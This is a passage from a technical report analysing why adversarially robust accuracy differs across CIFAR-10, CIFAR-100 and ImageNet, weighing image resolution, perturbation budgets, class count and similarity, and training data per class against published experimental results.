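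*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that if natural images sit far from the boundary of their class's region, it doesn't matter that most of the region's volume is near the boundary. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and found that it could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. None of this proves that a robust ImageNet classifier exists, because classes that occupy tiny volumes could still be very close to each other.

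### Why extra pixels need not help the attacker

Replacing every pixel of a CIFAR image with a 7×7 block of identical copies produces a 224×224 image, which has as many values as an ImageNet image. Is the enlarged image harder to classify robustly?

Enlarging a CIFAR image to 224×224 by repeating each pixel in a 7×7 block does not make robust classification harder, because a classifier can average each block and give the resulting 32×32 image to an ordinary CIFAR model. If the attacker can change every value by at most 8 levels out of 255, the average of a block also changes by at most 8 levels, even though the largest possible l2 change grows from 1.74 to 12.2 (with pixel values scaled to [0, 1]). For a linear classifier, the most an attacker can change the output is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Averaging splits each weight into 49 equal parts, so this sum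 stays the same. More generally, the sum does not grow with the input dimension $d$ if the weights shrink like $1/d$, but the weights in a standard random initialization shrink only like $1/\sqrt d$, so their sum grows like $\sqrt d$.

The same reasoning applies to real photographs, where the extra pixels do contain new detail. A classifier can always ignore that detail by shrinking the photograph, so at a fixed l-infinity budget, the best *possible* robust accuracy cannot fall as resolution rises. If actual networks get worse, the cause must be how people build or train them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reach a similar view and say that higher resolution should intuitively help with classifying images.

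Shafahi and colleagues proved the l2 version of this result for MNIST and tested it by copying pixels to enlarge the 28×28 digits to 56×56 and 112×112. Doubling the width this way doubles an image's l2 length, so their theorem predicts that the change needed to fool the best classifier also doubles. Ordinary networks instead became much easier to fool as the images grew. Adversarially trained networks matched the prediction, keeping the same accuracy against attacks about twice as large each time the width doubled, so the apparent effect of dimension had come from ordinary training.

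Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 by copying pixels. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same number of values per image (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 3,136 for the digits), but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. This is persuasive for a comparison with MNIST, but copying pixels adds no new detail, whereas a larger photograph also contains fine texture that a network may learn to use and an attacker can then alter.

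### Experiments that change the resolution

Resizing the same images can separate the effect of resolution from that of the number of classes. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) did this in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. What this report calls survival rate generally fell as the images grew. Under most of their attacks it was also low for very small images, perhaps because the networks overfitted. They used only ordinary training, and the MNIST result would lead one to expect lower robustness on larger images under that kind of training.

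Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues included adversarial training and started from large photographs, so their bigger images contained real detail. They used three datasets: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and pictures from 10 image generators, where the task is to name the generator. They shrank the images in each dataset to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across and trained 16 models at every size, using four networks, each with four levels of defence. For each model, they found the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

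Smaller changes were enough to fool the models on larger images. For the most robust model at each size, the mean squared change required fell by a factor of about 6 on the food images between 64 and 400 pixels, and by a factor of more than 20 on the generator images.

If the $\sqrt d$ argument were exactly right, the total l2 length needed to fool a network would stay constant and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold, whereas if extra pixels made no difference, the mean squared change would not fall. The results for the most robust models are in between. On the food images, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training withstood changes of about 4.5 levels per value at 64 pixels and 1.9 levels at 400 pixels, while the total l2 length rose from 2.0 to 5.2. Some undefended networks did much worse than even the $\sqrt d$ argument predicts. On the generator images, the required change for an ordinary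 ResNet-50 fell about 130-fold, possibly because the task depends on very faint cues.

The network's input size cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the four networks resized every input picture to 224×224 and still showed the same trend.

Adversarial training may also have been much weaker on the larger images, which could account for part of the fall. The training attack took up to 200 steps of size 0.01 and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. If each step had an l2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this kind of attack, the attack could travel a distance of at most 2. Spread evenly over the image, that is 4.6 levels per value at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400.

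Experiments on ImageNet itself suggest the opposite. Singh and colleagues took robust networks trained on 224-pixel images and tested them on images of other sizes without retraining. The table shows robust accuracy for their ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem, a convolutional network in which a few small convolutions replace the usual first step of cutting the image into patches.

| l-infinity budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
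|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At every perturbation budget, the best image size was 256 or 288 pixels, larger than the training size, even though larger images give the attacker more values to change. In a wider test at 4/255, all eight networks also did best at one of those sizes, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points. Most of the ConvNeXt-B's gain comes from higher clean accuracy, since its survival rate at 4/255 barely changed, from 73.9% at 224 pixels to 74.5% at 256. At 8/255, the larger size begins to help the attacker, and the survival rate falls from 40% at 224 pixels to 36% at 320.

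The largest model of this type gained more. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who trained the 71.0% ImageNet model, testing ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its l-infinity accuracy from 57.7% to 59.4% and its l2 accuracy from 47.0% to 56.2%. But the l2 budget is listed as 2 at both sizes, so the allowed change per pixel value was 30% smaller for the larger images. When Singh and colleagues raised the l2 budget in step with the resolution, the gains were marginal, so the 9-point rise is probably mostly the result of an easier test.

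Training on larger images doesn't seem to hurt robustness either. Wang and colleagues trained a medium-sized vision transformer on shrunken ImageNet images, mainly to save computing time. Before any full-size training, the version trained on 112-pixel images reached 39.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the version trained on 160-pixel images reached 43.2%. Their 71.0% model, the most robust on ImageNet, finished its training on 336-pixel images, which have 338,688 values, 110 times as many as a CIFAR image. This suggests that dimension isn't the main obstacle.

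None of these experiments adversarially trains the same network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 32, 64 and 224 pixels with a single l-infinity budget, which would be a cleaner test. Together they suggest that larger images can make networks with weak or no adversarial training less robust, and that well-trained ImageNet models gain about as much robust accuracy from the extra detail as they lose to the stronger attacker.

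### ImageNet at the CIFAR budget

The halved budget matters much more. In the table above, the same network's robust accuracy at 224 pixels falls from 56.1% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255. Each additional 2/255 also lowers accuracy by more than the previous one did, first by 9 points and then by 11, 12 and 13.

That network was trained for the smaller budget, so testing it at 8/255 is a little unfair. Singh and colleagues therefore trained some of their models for 25 more passes through the ImageNet training set at 8/255. They then adapted these models, again at 8/255, to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers-102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower). They compared the adapted models with XCiT models, a kind of vision transformer, from Debenedetti and colleagues. Each table cell gives robust accuracy at 8/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

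| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 56.1% (90.1%) | 32.2% (67.3%) | 25.0% (63.5%) | 47.9% (82.9%) |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 56.0% (92.7%) | 32.3% (72.3%) | 29.6% (68.6%) | 50.9% (80.4%) |
| XCiT-L | 57.6% (91.7%) | 35.1% (70.8%) | 28.7% (69.2%) | – |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 58.2% (93.6%) | 34.2% (74.8%) | 33.2% (71.7%) | 54.8% (84.0%) |

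With equal budgets, robust accuracy on ImageNet is 25 to 31 points lower than on CIFAR-10, and it is also lower than on CIFAR-100 for all four networks. On the leaderboard, ImageNet is only 15 points behind CIFAR-10 and well ahead of CIFAR-100. Equal budgets also remove ImageNet's high survival rate, which for ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem falls to 46%, the same as on CIFAR-100 and below the 62% on CIFAR-10. Much of ImageNet's apparent lead over CIFAR-100 therefore comes from its smaller budget on the leaderboard.

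This comparison is limited because the networks were designed for ImageNet, and their CIFAR scores are far below the records of about 75% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-100. Singh and colleagues expect that better tuning would raise the CIFAR scores. The ImageNet scores could probably rise too, since 25 passes over the training data is a short run. RobustBench doesn't score CIFAR models at 4/255, so the table can't be repeated at that smaller budget.

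A budget of 8/255 per pixel value on both datasets is a better basis for comparing ImageNet with CIFAR than an equal l2 length, even though it lets the attacker move an ImageNet image seven times as far in l2 terms. If the l2 length were fixed, enlarging a CIFAR image by copying its pixels would make it much easier to protect. Fixing the change per pixel avoids this problem. The choice of rule matters because it can reverse the order of the datasets. Giving both the same l2 length of 1.74 would reduce ImageNet's budget to only 1.1/255. ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem already scores 66.9% at 2/255, so under that rule it would do better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

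The Flowers-102 column is the best evidence here that large images are not the main cause of lower robust accuracy. Flowers-102 has about as many classes as CIFAR-100, images with 49 times as many values, and the same budget, but ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem scores 20 points higher on it. Some of that lead may come from pretraining on photographs of the same size, and flowers may be easier to tell apart than the CIFAR-100 classes. Still, the result shows that a network can reach robust accuracy close to that on CIFAR-10 with 224-pixel images and a budget of 8/255.

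Wang and colleagues give no score at 8/255 for their web-trained model, the best on ImageNet, which scored 71.0% at 4/255. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B scored 54.4% at 4/255 and 33.2% at 8/255 after they retrained it for the larger budget, a loss of 21 points. If the web-trained model lost about as much, it would score around 50% at 8/255, above the CIFAR-100 record and about 25 points below the CIFAR-10 record. This estimate is a guess based on one much smaller network.

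## The number of classes and how alike they are

The gap between the two CIFAR datasets has to come from their classes, which are more numerous and more alike in CIFAR-100 and have fewer training images each. Experiments show that robustness falls as researchers add classes, since each one gives an attacker another wrong answer to aim for. But the effect is much smaller than a simple count of classes would suggest, because an attacker can't reach most of the other classes from any one image.

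### The multiclass margin

An attack succeeds if it lifts the score of any wrong class above that of the correct one. Call each wrong class a rival. If $f(x)_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class, the margin of an image is

$$m(x)=\min_{k\neq y}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\delta)_y-f(x+\delta)_k\big].$$

The inner minimum is the smallest margin the attacker can reach against one rival class, and the outer minimum is the smallest of these across all rivals. The image is safe only if $m(x)$ is above zero. Adding a class adds a term to the outer minimum, which can lower $m(x)$ but cannot raise it.

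Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, use a version of this margin to prove that some images are safe. For each pair of classes they compute a number $K_{yk}$, an upper limit on how fast the gap between the two scores can change as the image changes. No attack within the budget can reach rival $k$ if

$$f(x)_y-f(x)_k>\varepsilon K_{yk}.$$

Each rival class therefore has its own safe distance, which is the score gap divided by $K_{yk}$. Whether the image is safe depends only on the smallest of these distances, so one close rival is enough to make it unsafe, even if a hundred others are distant.

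A harder set of classes can lower robust accuracy in three ways. There may be more incorrect classes that an attack could change the prediction to. Those classes may be closer to the correct one because the classes are more alike. Or an incorrect class may already have the highest score before any attack, which lowers clean accuracy.

The argument about added classes depends on the scores for the old classes staying the same. In practice researchers retrain the network, and finer labels might even help it by giving it more information about each image. But merging classes cannot lower the best possible robust accuracy. If a model distinguishes cats from dogs and we rename both answers "pet", it is still right on every image where it was right before, with or without an attack. A trained network may not reach the best possible accuracy, however.

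### What independent rivals would predict

A rough calculation shows how badly simple counting fails. It is only an illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose that an attacker can reach each rival with the same probability $q$, and that success against one rival says nothing about success against another. With $n$ rivals, this gives

$$\text{survival rate}=(1-q)^n .$$

The best CIFAR-10 model has a survival rate of 78% with 9 rivals, which gives a $q$ of about 2.7%. With the same $q$ and 99 rivals, the formula predicts a survival rate of about 7%, but the best CIFAR-100 model has a survival rate of 53.5%.

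The same calculation works for the ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem models that Singh and colleagues trained at 8/255 on four datasets.

| Model | Dataset | Rivals | Predicted survival rate | Actual survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record models | CIFAR-10 | 9 | used to set *q* | 78% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 99 | 7% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | CIFAR-10 | 9 | used to set *q* | 62% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 99 | 0.5% | 46% |
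| | Flowers-102 | 101 | 0.5% | 65% |
| | ImageNet | 999 | practically zero | 46% |

The predictions are far too low, and the ConvNeXt-B survival rates don't fall steadily as the number of rivals grows.

Both assumptions are probably wrong. Some rival classes are more likely than others to cause errors, since a small change to an image of a maple is much more likely to make the model predict "oak" than "bus". Failures also overlap, because when the model only just classifies an image correctly, small changes may be able to switch its prediction to any of several rivals, but the image counts as only one failure. The formula matches the 53.5% on CIFAR-100 with about 23 rivals of average CIFAR-10 strength, rather than the actual 99.

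### Experiments that change the number of classes

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of class count more directly by training networks on different numbers of classes from the same dataset, adding one class at a time. They used ordinary training on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Under several attacks, the survival rate fell on all three datasets as the number of classes grew, though with some random fluctuations.

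The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because the classes were added in label order and the training set grew with each one. The first two classes are airplanes and automobiles, and the next four are birds, cats, deer and dogs. Robust networks do worst on these four animals, so part of the fall in robust accuracy may come from which classes were added rather than how many.

Li and colleagues controlled for the size of the training set in a similar experiment on MNIST, again with ordinary training. They trained nine networks on between two and ten digits. In one version, they used every available image, so the total grew with the number of classes while the number per class stayed about the same. In the other, they fixed the total at 10,000 images, so the number per class fell from 5,000 to 1,000. In both versions, accuracy under a single-step attack fell as the number of classes rose,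 so neither the total nor the number per class can be the whole explanation. Lower clean accuracy cannot be the whole explanation either, because they chose MNIST for the fact that a network can classify all ten digits about as accurately as it classifies two.

These results are of limited use for explaining the benchmarks, because a network without adversarial training has little robustness to lose. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) ran the most relevant experiment, since they used adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5 and varied the number of classes by merging labels, so all the networks saw the same images.

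Qian and colleagues trained a series of networks to recognize one class, such as dogs, while merging more and more of the other classes. The first network learned all ten classes separately, the next treated two of the other classes as one, and so on until the last learned only "dog" and "not dog". They then gave every network the same test, in which an attack succeeded only if it made the network classify a dog as something else or something else as a dog. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

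Networks with fewer labels were more robust. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six improved robustness little, but reducing it to four or two improved it clearly. With ordinary training and clean images, networks with more labels did slightly better, so the extra labels provided useful information.

Every network took the same test, so the differences must come from training, not from extra wrong classes at test time. A network with ten labels also has to learn to resist attacks that this test doesn't include, such as making a cat look like an airplane to the network, and this may leave it less robust on dogs. In an ordinary benchmark the extra classes would also count at test time, so the full effect of class count should be larger than the one measured here. But the effect was already small between six and ten labels, which is a reason not to extrapolate it to a hundred.

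If simpler tasks give more robust networks, combining two-class networks might give a more robust ten-class model. Qian and colleagues trained ten networks, each to recognise one CIFAR-10 class, and predicted the class whose network gave the highest score. At 8/255, under 20-step PGD, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.4% with ResNet-18 and from 43.9% to 44.7% with ResNet-50. A small convolutional network gained more, from 30.3% to 33.6%. The ResNet gains of about one point are small for a method that uses ten networks instead of one, and these tests did not include AutoAttack.

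They also tried a two-level version that first chose a group of classes and then a class within it, but its robustness was poor. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) reports better results for a two-level design that separates living from non-living things. Its defence was randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, allowing provable guarantees. For the vehicle classes, certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct and provably stable answer) rose from 88.2% to 90.7% with moderate noise and from 79.6% to 85.9% with stronger noise. Splitting the classes can therefore help, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on the defence.

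### How much similar classes matter

Each CIFAR-10 class can be confused with nine others, so the number of classes cannot explain why some are classified less robustly than others. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained a wide residual network with the method of Mądry and colleagues and attacked it with PGD. Under attack, the network classified 71.6% of automobiles correctly but only 25.3% of cats. This 46-point gap is larger than the gap between the record robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Automobiles also had the highest accuracy and cats the lowest with three other training methods and under several other attacks, which suggests that the gap is due more to the images than to the method.

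Most mistakes under attack were between similar classes. Models misclassified cats as dogs, automobiles as trucks and airplanes as ships, and the reverse. Tian and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On STL-10, another ten-class dataset of animals and vehicles, attacks almost never caused a dog to be classified as a truck.

To see how much one close rival class matters, they took 200 test images of cats that an attack had made the network classify as dogs. They then removed all dogs from the training set and retrained the network. This time 119 of the cats withstood the attack, so a single rival was responsible for most of the failures. The other 81 were still misclassified. The formula for independent rivals leaves out this kind of overlap.

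Making a network more robust on one of two similar classes can also make it less robust on the other. Tian and colleagues trained a network with TRADES and lowered the robustness penalty for dogs from 6 to 0.5, leaving it at 6 for the other classes. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. The change seems to have moved the boundary between the two classes without making it easier to defend against attacks.

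These comparisons do not rule out other reasons that cats are hard to classify, such as their varied poses. Two experiments changed how alike the classes were without changing their number. In one, Tian and colleagues put coloured backgrounds behind the MNIST digits, so that some digits shared a background. After adversarial training, attacks mostly made the model mistake a digit for another with the same background. The backgrounds had almost no effect on the accuracy of ordinarily trained models, so a resemblance that does little harm on clean images can still help an attacker.

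Li and colleagues ran the other experiment on three sets of 11 classes, with 1,000 training images per class and the same image size and network throughout.

- **Styles:** the same photographs in 11 versions, the original and ten styles of photo editing. Two images from different classes can be nearly identical.
- **Contents:** ordinary photographs from 11 ImageNet classes.
- **Bands:** random noise, with all the pixel values of an image in one of 11 ranges, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47. Neighbouring classes differ in average brightness by about 24 levels, so a classifier that measures the average can withstand any change of less than about 12 levels.

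The networks were least robust on the styles, more robust on the ImageNet classes, and most robust on the bands. Letting the bands overlap made the networks less robust. The networks had only ordinary training and were tested against only a single-step attack, but the experiment shows that the number of classes alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be.

Even in a dataset with only ten classes, a few similar ones can account for much of the difficulty. Leino and Fredrikson trained networks on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of ten types of land. Their standard method certified 74.9% of images. When they allowed the network to answer with any group of up to three classes, certified accuracy rose to 90.8%. When they allowed only groups that combined a class with highways, rivers or two types of cropland, it rose to 81.9%, which is nearly half of that gain. Some of these images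 contain both a highway and a river, so part of the difficulty comes from ambiguous labels as well as similar classes.

### Mistakes within CIFAR-100's superclasses

CIFAR-100's classes are divided into 20 groups of five related classes, usually called superclasses. If similarity within superclasses caused most of the gap with CIFAR-10, a model that only had to predict the superclass should have much higher robust accuracy.

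Some evidence seems to support this. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, attacked two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with PGD at 8/255. Between 38% and 39% of the wrong answers were in the correct superclass. Only 4 of the 99 wrong classes belong to that superclass, so random mistakes would fall in it about 4% of the time. On average, each of those 4 classes was about 15 times as likely to be the wrong answer as a class outside the superclass.

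But an ordinary attack only has to make the answer wrong, so it tends to end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. This doesn't show whether the attack could have succeeded without that class. Ma and colleagues therefore designed an attack that succeeds only if the answer is outside the correct superclass. It tries each of the 95 classes outside the superclass. They ran it on 1,000 test images because it takes a lot of computation. The table gives accuracy with 200 attack steps.

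| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, exact class correct | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Clean, superclass correct | 69.8% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary attack, exact class correct | 20.9% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary attack, superclass correct | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Attack aimed outside the superclass, superclass correct | 24.0% | 28.8% |

Under the ordinary attack, ignoring mistakes within a superclass raises accuracy by about 15 points. Only two or three points of this gain remain when the attack aims outside the superclass. An attacker who cannot use the other four classes in the superclass can usually still make the model predict some class outside it.

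Confusion between classes in the same superclass accounts for a small part of the gap with CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 that Qian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 43.9% under 20-step PGD, and the one that Ma and colleagues trained with PGD on CIFAR-100 scored 21.4%. When any answer in the correct superclass counted as right, the CIFAR-100 network scored 24.6% under the 20-step version of the targeted attack. The gap was still about 19 points, down from 22.5, even though the network only had to choose between 20 superclasses.

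The true contribution of the superclasses is probably somewhat larger. Trying 95 targets in turn is a stronger attack than ordinary PGD, and an equally strong attack on the exact class would have lowered the 21.4%. The superclasses also group classes by meaning rather than appearance. Sharks are in the fish group and dolphins are among the aquatic mammals, so an attack that makes the model confuse these two similar-looking animals also changes the superclass.

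The networks in the table had learned the exact classes, and training for superclasses might work better. Ma and colleagues tried this with one network that chose the superclass and 20 more that each chose a class within one superclass. Against the attack aimed outside the superclass, this raised accuracy from 24.0% to 24.4% with PGD training and from 28.8% to 28.9% with TRADES. On 1,000 images, those gains are four images and one image, though Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant. The component networks were much smaller than ResNet-50, which may have limited their accuracy.

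Leino and Fredrikson found a clearer benefit when they let a network answer with any group of classes from one superclass and trained it to make those answers provably stable. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 28.1% to 32.3%, and clean accuracy from 47.3% to 52.0%. Their l2 budget was 0.141, less than a third of the usual CIFAR budget, so the gain might be different under the standard attacks.

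### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Researchers often score ImageNet models by top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores. RobustBench uses the stricter top-1 accuracy, which requires the right class to score highest. Top-5 scoring should make attacks harder, because a single change to the image has to raise the scores of five wrong classes above that of the right one. A model that gives several dog breeds similar scores would still be counted as correct as long as the right breed stayed in its top five.

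Leino and Fredrikson tested a related measure on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Their top-5 model can answer with a group of up to five classes. An answer counts as correct if the group includes the correct class and no attack within the budget can change the group. This is stricter than only requiring the correct class to stay in the top five, so the measure may understate how much top-5 scoring would help.

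| | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, top-1 | 47.3% | 28.1% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, top-5 | 70.6% | 36.0% | 51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, top-1 | 34.6% | 22.4% | 65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, top-5 | 53.7% | 27.7% | 52% |

With top-5 scoring, certified accuracy rose by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but clean accuracy rose by 23 and 19 points. The last column, which is the certified equivalent of survival rate, therefore fell. Fine distinctions seem to lower these models' clean accuracy more than their robustness, and many of the answers that top-5 scoring newly accepts are easy to attack. Clean accuracy also rose more than robust accuracy in the superclass experiments by Ma and colleagues, by about 11 points compared with two or three. If this also holds for full ImageNet, switching to top-5 scoring would raise the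 robust scores but would not remove most of the remaining failures.

### Ten-class subsets of ImageNet

Another way to separate the effect of the number of classes from that of image size is to use large photographs but only a few classes. Imagenette, a popular dataset for this, consists of ten ImageNet classes: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. According to *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2021), it has about 1,000 training images per class.

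Imagenette keeps ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same number as CIFAR-10, and its images are as large as ImageNet's. The ten classes are easy to tell apart, partly because Imagenette leaves out all but one of ImageNet's dog breeds. Since it has both fewer classes and less similar ones, a high score on Imagenette would not show that ImageNet is hard because it has 1,000 classes. Imagenette also has about 99% fewer training images, which should make robust training harder.

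Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 network architectures on both Imagenette and CIFAR-10, with the same l-infinity budget of 8/255. They then trained two of them, a vision transformer and a ResNet, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with similar settings. Their main measure is stricter than ordinary robust accuracy because it counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under all of several attacks, which use the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms (the l1 norm is the sum of all the changes).

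On this measure, the vision transformer scored 29.2% on CIFAR-10 and 24.8% on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes, while the ResNet scored 14.3% and 20.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the good ImageNet results to its larger and more varied training set, which has 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10. Their l1 and l2 budgets for ImageNet-sized images also allow about a fifth less change per pixel value than their CIFAR-10 budgets. The comparison therefore shows that other differences between the datasets can outweigh the effect of extra classes, but not that extra classes are harmless. Training one network on random sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same budget and the same number of images per class, would isolate the effect of class count much better.

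## Training images per class

CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. This could explain part of the gap in robust accuracy, because there are good reasons to think robust classifiers need more training images than ordinary ones. Researchers have since trained CIFAR-100 models on up to 500,000 extra images per class. Robust accuracy rose a lot, but it rose about as much on CIFAR-10, and the gap stayed between 27 and 30 points.

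### Why robustness can require more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove the claim for a toy problem with two classes. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, made by adding random noise to the average of its class:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z .$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, $\theta$ is a fixed list of numbers unknown to the learner, and $z$ is noise drawn separately for each number. A typical entry of $\theta$ has size 1. The noise level is $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, so when $d$ is large, each number contains more noise than signal.

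A single labelled example is enough to classify clean examples well. Let the weights of a linear classifier be $w = yx$, and compute the score $w\cdot x'$ for a new example $x'$ from the $+1$ class. Roughly,

$$w\cdot x' \;\approx\; \underbrace{d}_{\text{signal}} \;\pm\; \underbrace{\sigma^2\sqrt d}_{\text{noise}} \;=\; d \pm c^2 d .$$

The signal is the same in both examples, so it adds up over all $d$ numbers, while the noise in the two examples is unrelated and mostly cancels. If $c$ is small enough, the score has the right sign for at least 99% of new examples.

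The same classifier is easy to attack, because the damage to a linear score grows with the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight is mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so changing every number by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by about $\varepsilon\sigma d$, which exceeds the signal $d$ once $\varepsilon\sigma$ is greater than 1. Averaging $n$ labelled examples reduces the noise in each weight to about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack then fails on most examples if $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ is well below 1, which requires roughly

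$$n \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;=\; c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

So one example suffices for clean accuracy at any $d$, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with $\sqrt d$. (The budget $\varepsilon$ must also be well below 1, or the attacker could erase the signal itself.)

This calculation covers only one learning method, but Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method does much better. Any classifier learned from fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples has a robust error of nearly one half or more, which is little or no better than always naming the same class. A few noisy examples reveal little about $\theta$, so even the best estimate of it is small in every entry. If every entry is within the attacker's budget, the attacker can subtract the estimate from one class and add it to the other, and the training data then no longer helps to tell the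 two classes apart.

The toy problem leaves out most of what matters for comparing the CIFAR datasets. Its two class averages are exact opposites, so every example is equally informative about both classes, and having few images per class is the same as having few in total. CIFAR-100 has as many training images in total as CIFAR-10, but fewer per class. The factor $\sqrt d$ is the same for both datasets, so it can't explain the difference in robust accuracy.

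Real images may also need far fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues note that the noise in photographs could be much smaller than in their model, and that a learner with the right built-in assumptions could avoid the limit. They give a second toy problem in which every number is $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier can undo any attack with $\varepsilon<1$ by rounding each number to the nearer value, so one example is again enough. Adding a similar rounding step to a network reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

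Their experiments with real images do support the general claim. An adversarially trained network classified nearly all CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. On SVHN, a house-number dataset with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller number of training images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, researchers usually continue for as long as they can, since test accuracy rarely suffers. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on the test images. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the 100th of 200 passes through the training images, when the training schedule first reduced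 the size of the weight updates.

The table gives test accuracy under a PGD attack, at its peak and at the end of training.

| Dataset and attack | Peak | End of training | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 0.13 |
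| CIFAR-100, l2 0.5 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 1.25 |

The number of images per class does not seem to explain overfitting by itself. CIFAR-100 has fewer images per class than CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy falls much more only under l2 attacks. Under l-infinity attacks, the two datasets have similar falls. ImageNet has by far the largest fall, even though it has 26 times as many images as either CIFAR dataset. However, its robust accuracy also swung widely between the last few passes through the training data.

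Robust overfitting can't account for the gap in robust accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Researchers now routinely avoid this overfitting by early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy on a separate set of images was highest. Early stopping doesn't narrow the gap, since CIFAR-100 is 28.7 points behind CIFAR-10 at the peak and 27.2 points behind at the end of training.

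Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, masking parts of each image and blending pairs of images. None did much better than early stopping except adding unlabelled images, which sometimes produced a more robust network. This fits the idea that adversarial training is short of data.

### Extra real images and pre-training

The most direct way to test for a shortage of training images is to add more. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) added images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that the CIFAR images also came from. They labeled these images with a non-robust classifier, kept the highest-scoring ones for each class, and mixed them with the original training images at a ratio of 7 to 3.

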